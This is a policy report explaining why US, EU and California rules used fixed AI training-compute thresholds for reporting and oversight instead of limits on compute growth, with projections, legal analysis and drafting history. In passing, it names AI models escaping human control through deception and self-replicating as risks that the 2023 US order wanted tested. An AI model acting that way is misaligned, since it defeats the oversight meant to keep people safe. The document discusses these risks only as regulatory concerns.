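# Why governments adopted fixed AI compute thresholds and not limits on compute growth

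## What a compute threshold does and what a growth limit would do

A compute threshold is a rule that uses the amount of computation spent on training an AI model to decide which models a government will oversee. Between 2023 and 2024, the United States, the European Union and California's legislature each adopted one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, combined a threshold of 10^26 with a cost test. All three attached duties to models above the threshold, but none limited how fast training compute could grow, though developers were increasing it four- or fivefold a year at the time. Proposals to restrict growth already existed. OpenAI had written in early 2023 about agreeing to limit the growth of compute for new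 models, and an open letter that March asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

### Training compute and how to count it

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Each pass takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.

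People write these totals as powers of ten because they are so large. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is therefore ten times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP is at twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Outsiders can estimate the total compute used to train a model from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1×10^14 operations of the relevant kind per second, so 25,000 of them running at top speed for 95 days would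 perform about 6.4×10^25 operations. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they averaged a third of their top speed, the total would be about 2.1×10^25. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a large public database of training runs, lists the same figure for GPT-4 and marks it as a low-precision estimate.

If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training text, a second method is to count roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment of text. Often neither figure is public. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2025) lists two alternatives: estimating compute from the training budget or from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2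 on average. Outsiders trying to tell whether a recent model falls just above or just below a legal threshold often face an error of about that size.

Compute on this scale has become ordinary. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. At that rate, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

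### Why more compute has tended to mean more capable models

Developers can use extra operations to train a bigger model, to train on more text, or both. For most of the past decade, each increase brought a fairly predictable improvement, regular enough that researchers called the pattern scaling laws. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over ten years to increases in scale. It also called compute the best available predictor of broad capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still describes progress as dominated by scale. Compute also appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate how much a run will use before starting it, when there is no model yet to test.

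The relationship between compute and capability has exceptions, and GPT-5 was a large one in 2025. OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI judged that it probably still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The improvement came from post-training, in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI roughly estimated that new techniques allowed $20 million of initial training plus about $2 million of post-training to match what had previously taken around $200 million of initial training. Chip supply also mattered. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Grok 4 is an exception in the other direction. Elon Musk's company xAI trained it on more data than any developer had used before, but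 assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

Training compute is probably best treated as a coarse measure of capability. A hundredfold difference in compute between two models is good evidence of which is more capable, but a twofold difference is weak evidence, especially when the models come from companies with different methods.

### Four rules that can share one number

Much of the confusion about compute rules arises because the same figure, such as 10^26, can appear in rules with quite different consequences.

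A *reporting threshold* requires developers to give the government information about any model that exceeds it. They may still train the model, and may train one ten times larger the next year. The 2023 US executive order on AI worked this way.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties unless it can show otherwise. Having to make that case is a heavier burden than filing a report, but the Act sets no maximum model size. SB 1047 would similarly have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models", meaning those large and costly enough to fall under the bill, without capping their size.

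A *compute ceiling* is a ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would prohibit the runs that developers only had to report under the American order.

A *growth limit* is also a ban, but the largest permitted training run grows on a schedule, for example by doubling each year. A relative threshold covers any model trained with more than some fraction, perhaps a tenth, of the compute used in the largest run so far. It rises exactly as fast as developers choose to scale, so it keeps the group of regulated models small without restraining anyone's growth. People sometimes mistake it for a growth limit because both rise over time.

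A growth limit could apply to the largest single run or to the total stock of computing power, and these grow at different speeds. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth of the stock at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, against roughly fivefold for frontier training runs. Doubling as the legal maximum would therefore cut more deeply into the second than into the first. It would also leave different things free. Under a limit on the largest run, the owner of the Atlanta site could still train two dozen GPT-4-sized models every month. (Who would set the baseline, measure compliance and divide the allowance among companies are harder problems, and they belong with the technical case.)

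### The same start under two growth rates

Suppose the world's largest training run used 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023. In one scenario, developers keep scaling the largest run by a factor of 4.5 a year. In the other, a rule lets it at most double each year, and developers use the whole allowance. If C is the starting size and g is the yearly growth factor, the largest run after t years is C × g^t, and it reaches a threshold T after ln(T/C) ÷ ln(g) years.

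| Years after the start | Largest run at 4.5-fold growth (FLOP) | Largest run under a twofold limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 |
| 1 | 9.0×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 |
| 2 | 4.1×10^26 | 8.0×10^25 |
| 3 | 1.8×10^27 | 1.6×10^26 |
| 4 | 8.2×10^27 | 3.2×10^26 |
| 5 | 3.7×10^28 | 6.4×10^26 |

The unrestricted path passes 10^26 operations after about 1.1 years and the limited path after about 2.3, a delay of about fifteen months. By the fifth year, the unrestricted path reaches 58 times as much compute as the limited one.

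A reporting threshold at 10^26 changes neither column. The company files a report after thirteen months on the first path and after twenty-eight on the second, and the runs go ahead. A company might shrink a run to avoid the paperwork, but the rule doesn't stop it or a competitor from exceeding the threshold. A ceiling at 10^26 would end both columns at that number.

The starting figure fits GPT-4 in March 2023, but GPT-4 was not the largest training run of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023, used 5×10^25 for training. Starting from there, the unrestricted path passes 10^26 in under six months and the limited one in exactly a year, and the fifth-year values rise to about 9.2×10^28 and 1.6×10^27. These values still differ by a factor of 58, because the factor depends only on the two growth rates.

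The growth rate matters more because differences in it compound. Epoch AI earlier estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. It tested that range by projecting forward from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020 at 3×10^23 FLOP. Fourfold growth predicts a largest run of 1×10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 appeared, and fivefold growth predicts 3×10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard put growth since 2020 at 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for its fivefold estimate. Over five years from the same start, fourfold growth leads to a largest run of 2×10^28 FLOP, and sixfold growth leads to nearly 1.6×10^29.

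Events so far have loosely followed the first column. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model thought to exceed 10^26, the American and Californian threshold, though GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had probably crossed the European one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) records xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26. That was about ten months later than the smooth curve implies, but Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6×10^26, more than the 3.6×10^26 the curve predicts for that date. The largest runs grow in jumps, as new data centers open. A twofold limit starting from GPT-4's release would have allowed about 7.6×10^25 by February 2025, and Grok-3 would have exceeded it by a factor of six. Gemini Ultra would also have exceeded the limit, within nine months of GPT-4's release.

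Since then the projection has exceeded the publicly known training runs. Extended to December 2026, it gives about 5.6×10^27 FLOP, whereas the largest run that Epoch AI names is Grok 4, at around 5×10^26. Some of that gap probably reflects compute that developers haven't disclosed. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president Greg Brockman describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, but calculating total compute would also require the run's duration. Some of the gap may be a real slowdown, like the one with GPT-5. Growth could slow further without any law. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs beyond roughly nine months stop making economic sense. The trend reaches that length around 2027. The left-hand column is an extrapolation,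 and a growth limit would restrain developers only to the extent that they would otherwise have increased compute faster.

### What the evidence can show about the choice

The legal texts show what each body required and of whom, but contain very little about motive. Drafting records and officials' recollections are better evidence of motive, although a participant's account given two years later is usually tidier than the negotiation was. Technical papers can establish that a growth limit would have been difficult to run, but other evidence is needed to show that officials had this reason in mind. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 help in judging whether the choice was a good one, but cannot have influenced anybody in 2023. Governments have also restricted computing power directly in other settings, notably through export controls on chips, and any explanation based on a general unwillingness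 to do so has to account for those cases. Governments' replies to the pause letter are also useful because the letter had publicly raised the question of pace with them.

Asking why governments adopted fixed thresholds and not growth limits suggests that they considered both. The drafting record contains no mention of a growth limit, so it can't confirm this. The record would look the same if nobody involved had thought of a growth limit, if someone had raised the idea in a meeting and a colleague had quickly dismissed it, if a memo on it existed but remained unpublished, or if the drafters had thought it was outside their legal powers and never written it down.

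Finding no mention of a growth limit in the published record is stronger evidence that drafters never seriously discussed one if such a discussion was likely to leave a trace. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that they did discuss one. If four in five such discussions would show up in the record, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to about 17%. If only one in ten would show up, it falls only to 47%. In both cases, the lack of any mention is, if anything, evidence against the claim that officials considered a growth limit and rejected it. The three records also differ in how much they would preserve. White House staff draft an executive order in private and publish the result. The EU institutions published their opening positions on the AI Act and then negotiated the final text behind closed doors. A California bill leaves successive public versions, committee analyses and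 letters from supporters and opponents, so finding no mention there is stronger evidence than finding none in the record of the executive order.

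## The 2023 United States order and its 10^26 reporting line

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it dealt with matters other than compute, such as hiring, housing, healthcare and the government's own use of AI. The compute threshold is in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from the largest AI developers.

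### Who had to report, and what

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined such a model mostly by its capabilities. The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model that meets this definition counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

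The order also required companies to report planned training, for which a definition by capability doesn't work, so it set compute lines for Commerce to use until the department wrote its own. The main line was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. GPT-3 was trained with more compute than that, so it would have been over the line if its training data had been mostly DNA sequences. The order gives no reason for the lower figure, but a plausible one is that biological models are much smaller than chatbots and their most worrying use is more specific. Both lines count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by switching to chips that calculate in whole numbers.

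Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data center with fast connections between them. At top speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At a third of top speed, which is more realistic, it would need about five weeks. Reaching the threshold would take some 320,000 of the A100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4, roughly thirteen times as many as OpenAI is thought to have had for that run. The hardware threshold was therefore looser than the one for models. A company that trained for 90 days at a third of top speed could pass 10^26 operations on a cluster with about 40% of the reportable speed, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

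People easily confuse total operations with operations per second. A 2024 KSL news story, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, describes 10^26 as a number of calculations per second. The order's 10^26 line counts the total operations used in a training run, which a machine that fast could reach in one second.

Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (the adjusted parameters, which a thief would want to steal), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government published its own testing guidance, these were the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

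The order did not make training or release conditional on the answers, so a company could report a worrying result, describe what it had done about it, and carry on. A contemporary essay, *On the Executive Order*, summed up the practical rule as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us".

### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The order let the Commerce Department redefine all these technical conditions and required it to update them regularly, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The 10^26 line was therefore a default that the department could change without further action by Congress or the President.

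On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent companies a one-off mandatory survey. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

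The proposal would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the hardware line, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add.

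The draft also settled some questions the order had left open. It counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, and it defined training to include fine-tuning and learning from human feedback as well as the first long run through the data. It raised the minimum connection speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one building. Biological models were to get a separate survey.

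The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all well-resourced technology firms. It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is very little work for a company that can afford a training run of this size, and gives it little reason to train a smaller model.

The bureau also predicted in its Federal Register notice that more companies would qualify as the technology advanced, but said that updates to the technical conditions might keep their number down. In practice, that means raising the threshold as models grow. The threshold was fixed on paper, but the bureau expected it to rise with the frontier, somewhat like a relative threshold. The notice does not discuss using the same power to limit the frontier's growth.

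### A legal power to ask questions

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The proposed rule sets out the several steps that connect that law to a questionnaire for AI companies.

The Act lets the President make sure that American industry can supply what national defense needs. One provision allows him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person when he judges it necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. The provision expressly covers studies of whether the industrial base can support national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau was already using it to survey other industries.

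The bureau then connected AI to defense. Manufacturers were building AI models into military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. The bureau argued that the government needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for work in which accidents can kill people, and whether foreign adversaries could steal or sabotage them. It said the government would use the answers partly to decide whether to act "to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models".

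On its face, then, the legal case for the 10^26 line was partly a case for more AI development, but it shouldn't be read as a full account of anyone's motives. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the 2022 controls on chip exports to China in a public interview, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He said that officials have to state the justification that lets them use a legal power, but they don't have to list every reason they had in mind. The order's list of red-team topics, which includes self-replication, suggests that its drafters were worried about more than military supply.

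Republicans in Congress objected even to collecting the information. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that at a House hearing that December, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, called this use of the Act inconsistent and concerning. She noted that the administration had invoked emergency powers for AI but hadn't used them to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* reproduces an exchange in which Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for securing munitions in wartime, and that the AI companies had nothing to do with defense supply chains. Raimondo answered by citing other recent uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors. The foundation, which opposed the order,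 did not accept this as a defense.

Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made a narrower objection in testimony to the House. He accepted that the President could direct agencies to gather information, apply their existing powers and manage the government's own use of AI, but he argued that Section 4.2 misused the Act by imposing new obligations on private companies. An opening statement at a House hearing argued that Congress had deliberately not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

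The wartime argument is the weakest of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical* confirms that presidents used the Act most heavily between 1950 and 1953, but Congress has renewed it many times since. The Act's definition of national defense originally centered on the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, and now includes energy production, homeland security and space. The Act also gives the government broad power to demand information. Chilson's objection is stronger, because a permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter looks more like regulation than an occasional industry survey does. No court ruled on the objection before the order ended.

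The Act's information power could not have supported a limit on training, because the only thing it forbids is refusing to answer. A limit would have needed another part of the Act, most likely the part that lets the President prioritize defense contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian users. A president might have reserved a share of advanced chips for defense on that basis, which would have slowed private training as a side effect.

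A growth limit would be much harder to justify under the Act. Its purpose would be to hold back private training because the resulting models might be dangerous, and it wouldn't direct chips to defense contractors. The Act also lets the government allocate materials in the civilian market only if they are scarce and essential to defense, and the government can't otherwise get them without serious disruption. Lawyers could have argued that slower AI development was itself a defense need. But given the resistance to even a questionnaire and the Supreme Court's recent skepticism of large new powers found in old statutes, a cap based on this Act alone would probably have failed.

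The lack of legal authority is therefore a good explanation for why the order contained no cap, but an incomplete one, because section 4.2 also drew on a second law that could stop a training run. For foreign customers renting American cloud computers, it invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency. The drafters still used this law mainly to require reports. Cloud companies would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines for a large training run, again above 10^26 operations by default. The only prohibition the drafters specified was on supplying foreign resellers who refused to pass on the same information.

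### Where the number came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The best public evidence is Senate testimony from earlier in 2023 by two former White House officials who worked at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organization with a long history of defense work.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, described the basic scheme of section 4.2 six months before the order. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), he recommended that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models "above a certain size". He named the legal authority that the order would use but gave no numerical threshold.

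The 10^26 figure appeared in September, when Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, suggested applying security requirements to frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He described such models as "several times larger than any AI system made before". That description fits the estimates for GPT-4, the largest known model that autumn. About five weeks after Biden signed the order, Gemini Ultra came within a factor of two of the threshold.

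Later descriptions agree with Alstott's. The 2024 proposed rule says the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". According to KSL, the people who wrote such rules called the figure an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. The idea of a training-compute threshold also had support well beyond RAND. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI laboratories had backed one. None of these accounts ties 10^26 to a particular danger. The evidence suggests that someone looked for a round number a little above the compute used for any existing model, so that companies would have to report the next generation of models but none already on the market.

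The executive order allowed companies to train models above 10^26 operations as long as they filed a report. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected on a podcast in 2024 that 10^26 might be "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". That would be a serious argument against a compute ceiling, but it doesn't apply to a reporting requirement.

Accounts differ on how much of section 4.2 RAND wrote. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had played a large part, but the most detailed official account of that report comes from a political opponent of the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny that, according to Politico, RAND personnel had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter also said that Matheny had acknowledged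 RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was also concerned about RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, records a gift of $10.5 million to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The gift shows a shared interest in the subject, but not who chose the 10^26 threshold.

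The letter's hostile framing, which presents the order as a plan to censor speech, is a reason for caution about its details. The core claim is still credible, because the resemblance between the testimonies and the order is close and anyone can check it. Cruz went too far, however, in claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It took up most of his subjects and weakened several of the measures:

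| Subject | Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | Report those with more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large job | Report those above 10^20 operations per second; identity checks aimed at foreign cloud customers |
| Models above 10^26 | Keep them secure during and after training | Tell the government what security is in place |
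| Safety assessment | Independent review before, during and after training | Send the government the company's own test results |
| Unsafe models | The government could hold back further development and release | No such power |

The hardware threshold also changed considerably. Ten thousand A100s have a top speed of about 3×10^18 operations per second, about 3% of the figure in the order, and even 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s reach about 10% of that figure.

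The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether anyone considered slowing development. A month before the order, a researcher from the organization that reportedly helped to draft it told the Senate that the government could stop work on an unsafe model until its developer had fixed the problem. Matheny had gone further in April, describing chips that officials could throttle remotely and research into controls built into chips to prevent anyone from training a large model without security safeguards. People close to the drafting had therefore discussed restraints in public, but these would have applied to particular models or users that failed a safety or security condition, and none would have set a pace for the whole industry.

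The pace of AI development also came up at the hearing where Matheny testified, a few weeks after the open letter on pausing large training runs. Senator Mike Rounds asked how Congress should balance demand for more AI research against "calls to pause its development". Matheny's opening statement didn't discuss a pause. Neither his list of recommendations nor Alstott's includes a limit on the growth of compute, and section 4.2 and the 2024 proposed rule don't mention one even to reject it. No published source shows officials considering a growth limit while they drafted the order. They may have discussed one privately, but the public record suggests that they were choosing between reporting and conditional approval, and chose reporting.

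The administration's statements help explain why a limit on compute growth would have had little support inside it. According to the order's opening section, the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told CSIS in December 2024 that the administration had tried to take a light touch, including in the executive order. He compared safety rules for AI with those for early railroads, which he said let the trains run faster: "You can go faster when you go safer." In September 2024, the month of Commerce's proposed rule, senior White House officials met the heads of AI, chip, data center and utility companies to find out what was holding up construction, and the government then tried to speed up their permits.

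Buchanan told Schneider in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that research on scaling between 2018 and 2020 had convinced him computing power was the "fulcrum" of AI's effect on international affairs. He concluded that America should hold as large a lead over China as it could, and he regretted that the export controls hadn't gone further sooner. An official who sees compute as the source of national advantage has a reason to count it at home and deny it to rivals, but no reason to ration it among American companies. Buchanan was speaking after the event and for himself, and in December 2024 he had obvious reasons to present the order as business-friendly to an incoming Republican administration, but the rest of the record is consistent with his account.

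### Voluntary review in place of a number

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule. The 10^26 line had lasted less than fifteen months, and Grok-3, the first model publicly known to exceed it, came out in February 2025. Developers planning runs of that size would still have had to report them while the order was in force, and xAI, Grok-3's developer, was presumably planning one in 2024. Because the reports are confidential by law, outsiders can't tell how many were filed or whether officials learned anything from them.

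The replacement, Executive Order 14409, came on June 2, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The order does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to, and gave agencies until August 1 to develop a definition. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency would build classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the qualifying score. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing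 frontier models before release.

A test score can identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and it can clear a harmless one that took a lot. But the score comes late in development, and if the test is secret, a company may not be able to predict the result. The 2023 order gave the government some notice of what companies were about to train. Under the 2026 order, officials wait until a model is nearly finished and rely on its developer to submit it. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline to take part.

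Even this version was hard to get signed. Trump had been due to approve a stronger draft on May 21 but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) says that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both played a key role in dissuading him. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) likewise attributes the delay to worries about regulation. This is an unusual case in which the public record shows a president turning down a stronger AI measure. The dispute was about oversight of finished models, and nobody in these accounts was arguing over how much compute companies could use.

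Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give a government institute access to new models before release, in an arrangement that Buchanan described as entirely voluntary. Trump's 2026 order extends that approach and does not restore mandatory reporting. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the same administration also compelled Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. That intervention went much further than anything in section 4.2, and it targeted one model because of its capabilities.

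### Compute figures in federal bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the revoked order, to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. Companies that refused could not deploy their systems.

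| Measure | What brings a model in | What the developer has to do | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Report plans, security and test results | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A score on classified hacking tests | Nothing; may offer the model for review before release | None |
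| S. 2938 (introduced 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in federal evaluation before deployment | None |

S. 2938 shows that a fixed compute line can trigger much heavier requirements than reporting. A statute could also have supplied the legal authority that the Defense Production Act lacked, because Congress can regulate AI companies directly instead of relying on a power to survey industry. The bill's sponsors used that authority to control deployment. A company could still train a model a hundred times larger than its last one, but the model would have to go through evaluation before anyone outside the company could use it.

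Other federal proposals set their scope differently. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would also require evaluation before deployment, but it covers algorithms that affect decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, where a small model can do as much harm as a large one. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft, is closer to the 2023 order in subject. The Congressional Research Service's brief summary describes it as covering transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models, and gives no compute figure. Separate bills would pause or ban some AI development outright, and they belong with government responses to calls for a slowdown.

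## The European Union's 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

Unlike the American reporting threshold, the European Union's threshold is still in force, and it triggers continuing duties backed by fines. It is part of the AI Act, a broad law that also covers uses of AI such as hiring software and medical devices. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*). Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since August 2025.

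### How the presumption works

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describe these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials can judge this with benchmarks and other tests, but under the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

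The EU gives its reasoning in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and help courts interpret it. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It calls the figure an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology and industry change and supplemented with benchmarks.

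The rule therefore defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, but its compute threshold is fixed. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023. As developers train larger models, it falls further behind, and the presumption that it matches the most advanced ones becomes less accurate. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (representing the member governments) objects.

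The Act gives two examples of developments that might require a change to the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But more efficient hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more companies reach the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. The Act doesn't specify which matters more. If the aim is to track the most advanced models, the threshold probably has to go up.

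Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that a delegated act can change only the non-essential elements of a law. A delegated act could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26, but turning it into a ban on larger training runs or a yearly allowance would almost certainly require new legislation.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can argue that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

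The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP could qualify if it performed unusually well or if much of European industry depended on it. The provider of a designated model can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

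### The duties above the line

Every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small, has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of this. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
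- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. Under the end of Article 55, as reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

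None of these duties restricts the size or timing of the next training run. A company that has just trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP can start training one with 2×10^26 FLOP the next day, and the same duties apply to both. Testing and documentation take staff time, but they don't grow in proportion to compute, so compliance costs, if anything, become a smaller share of the budget as models get larger.

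The duty to mitigate risk comes closest to a limit on compute growth. Under the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, a company that signs up agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment could stop a training run, but the code is voluntary, the company makes the initial judgment, and the condition depends on what a particular model might do. A developer whose safeguards kept up could increase its compute tenfold a year and still comply.

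The Commission's enforcement powers are strong, but they also apply to particular models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

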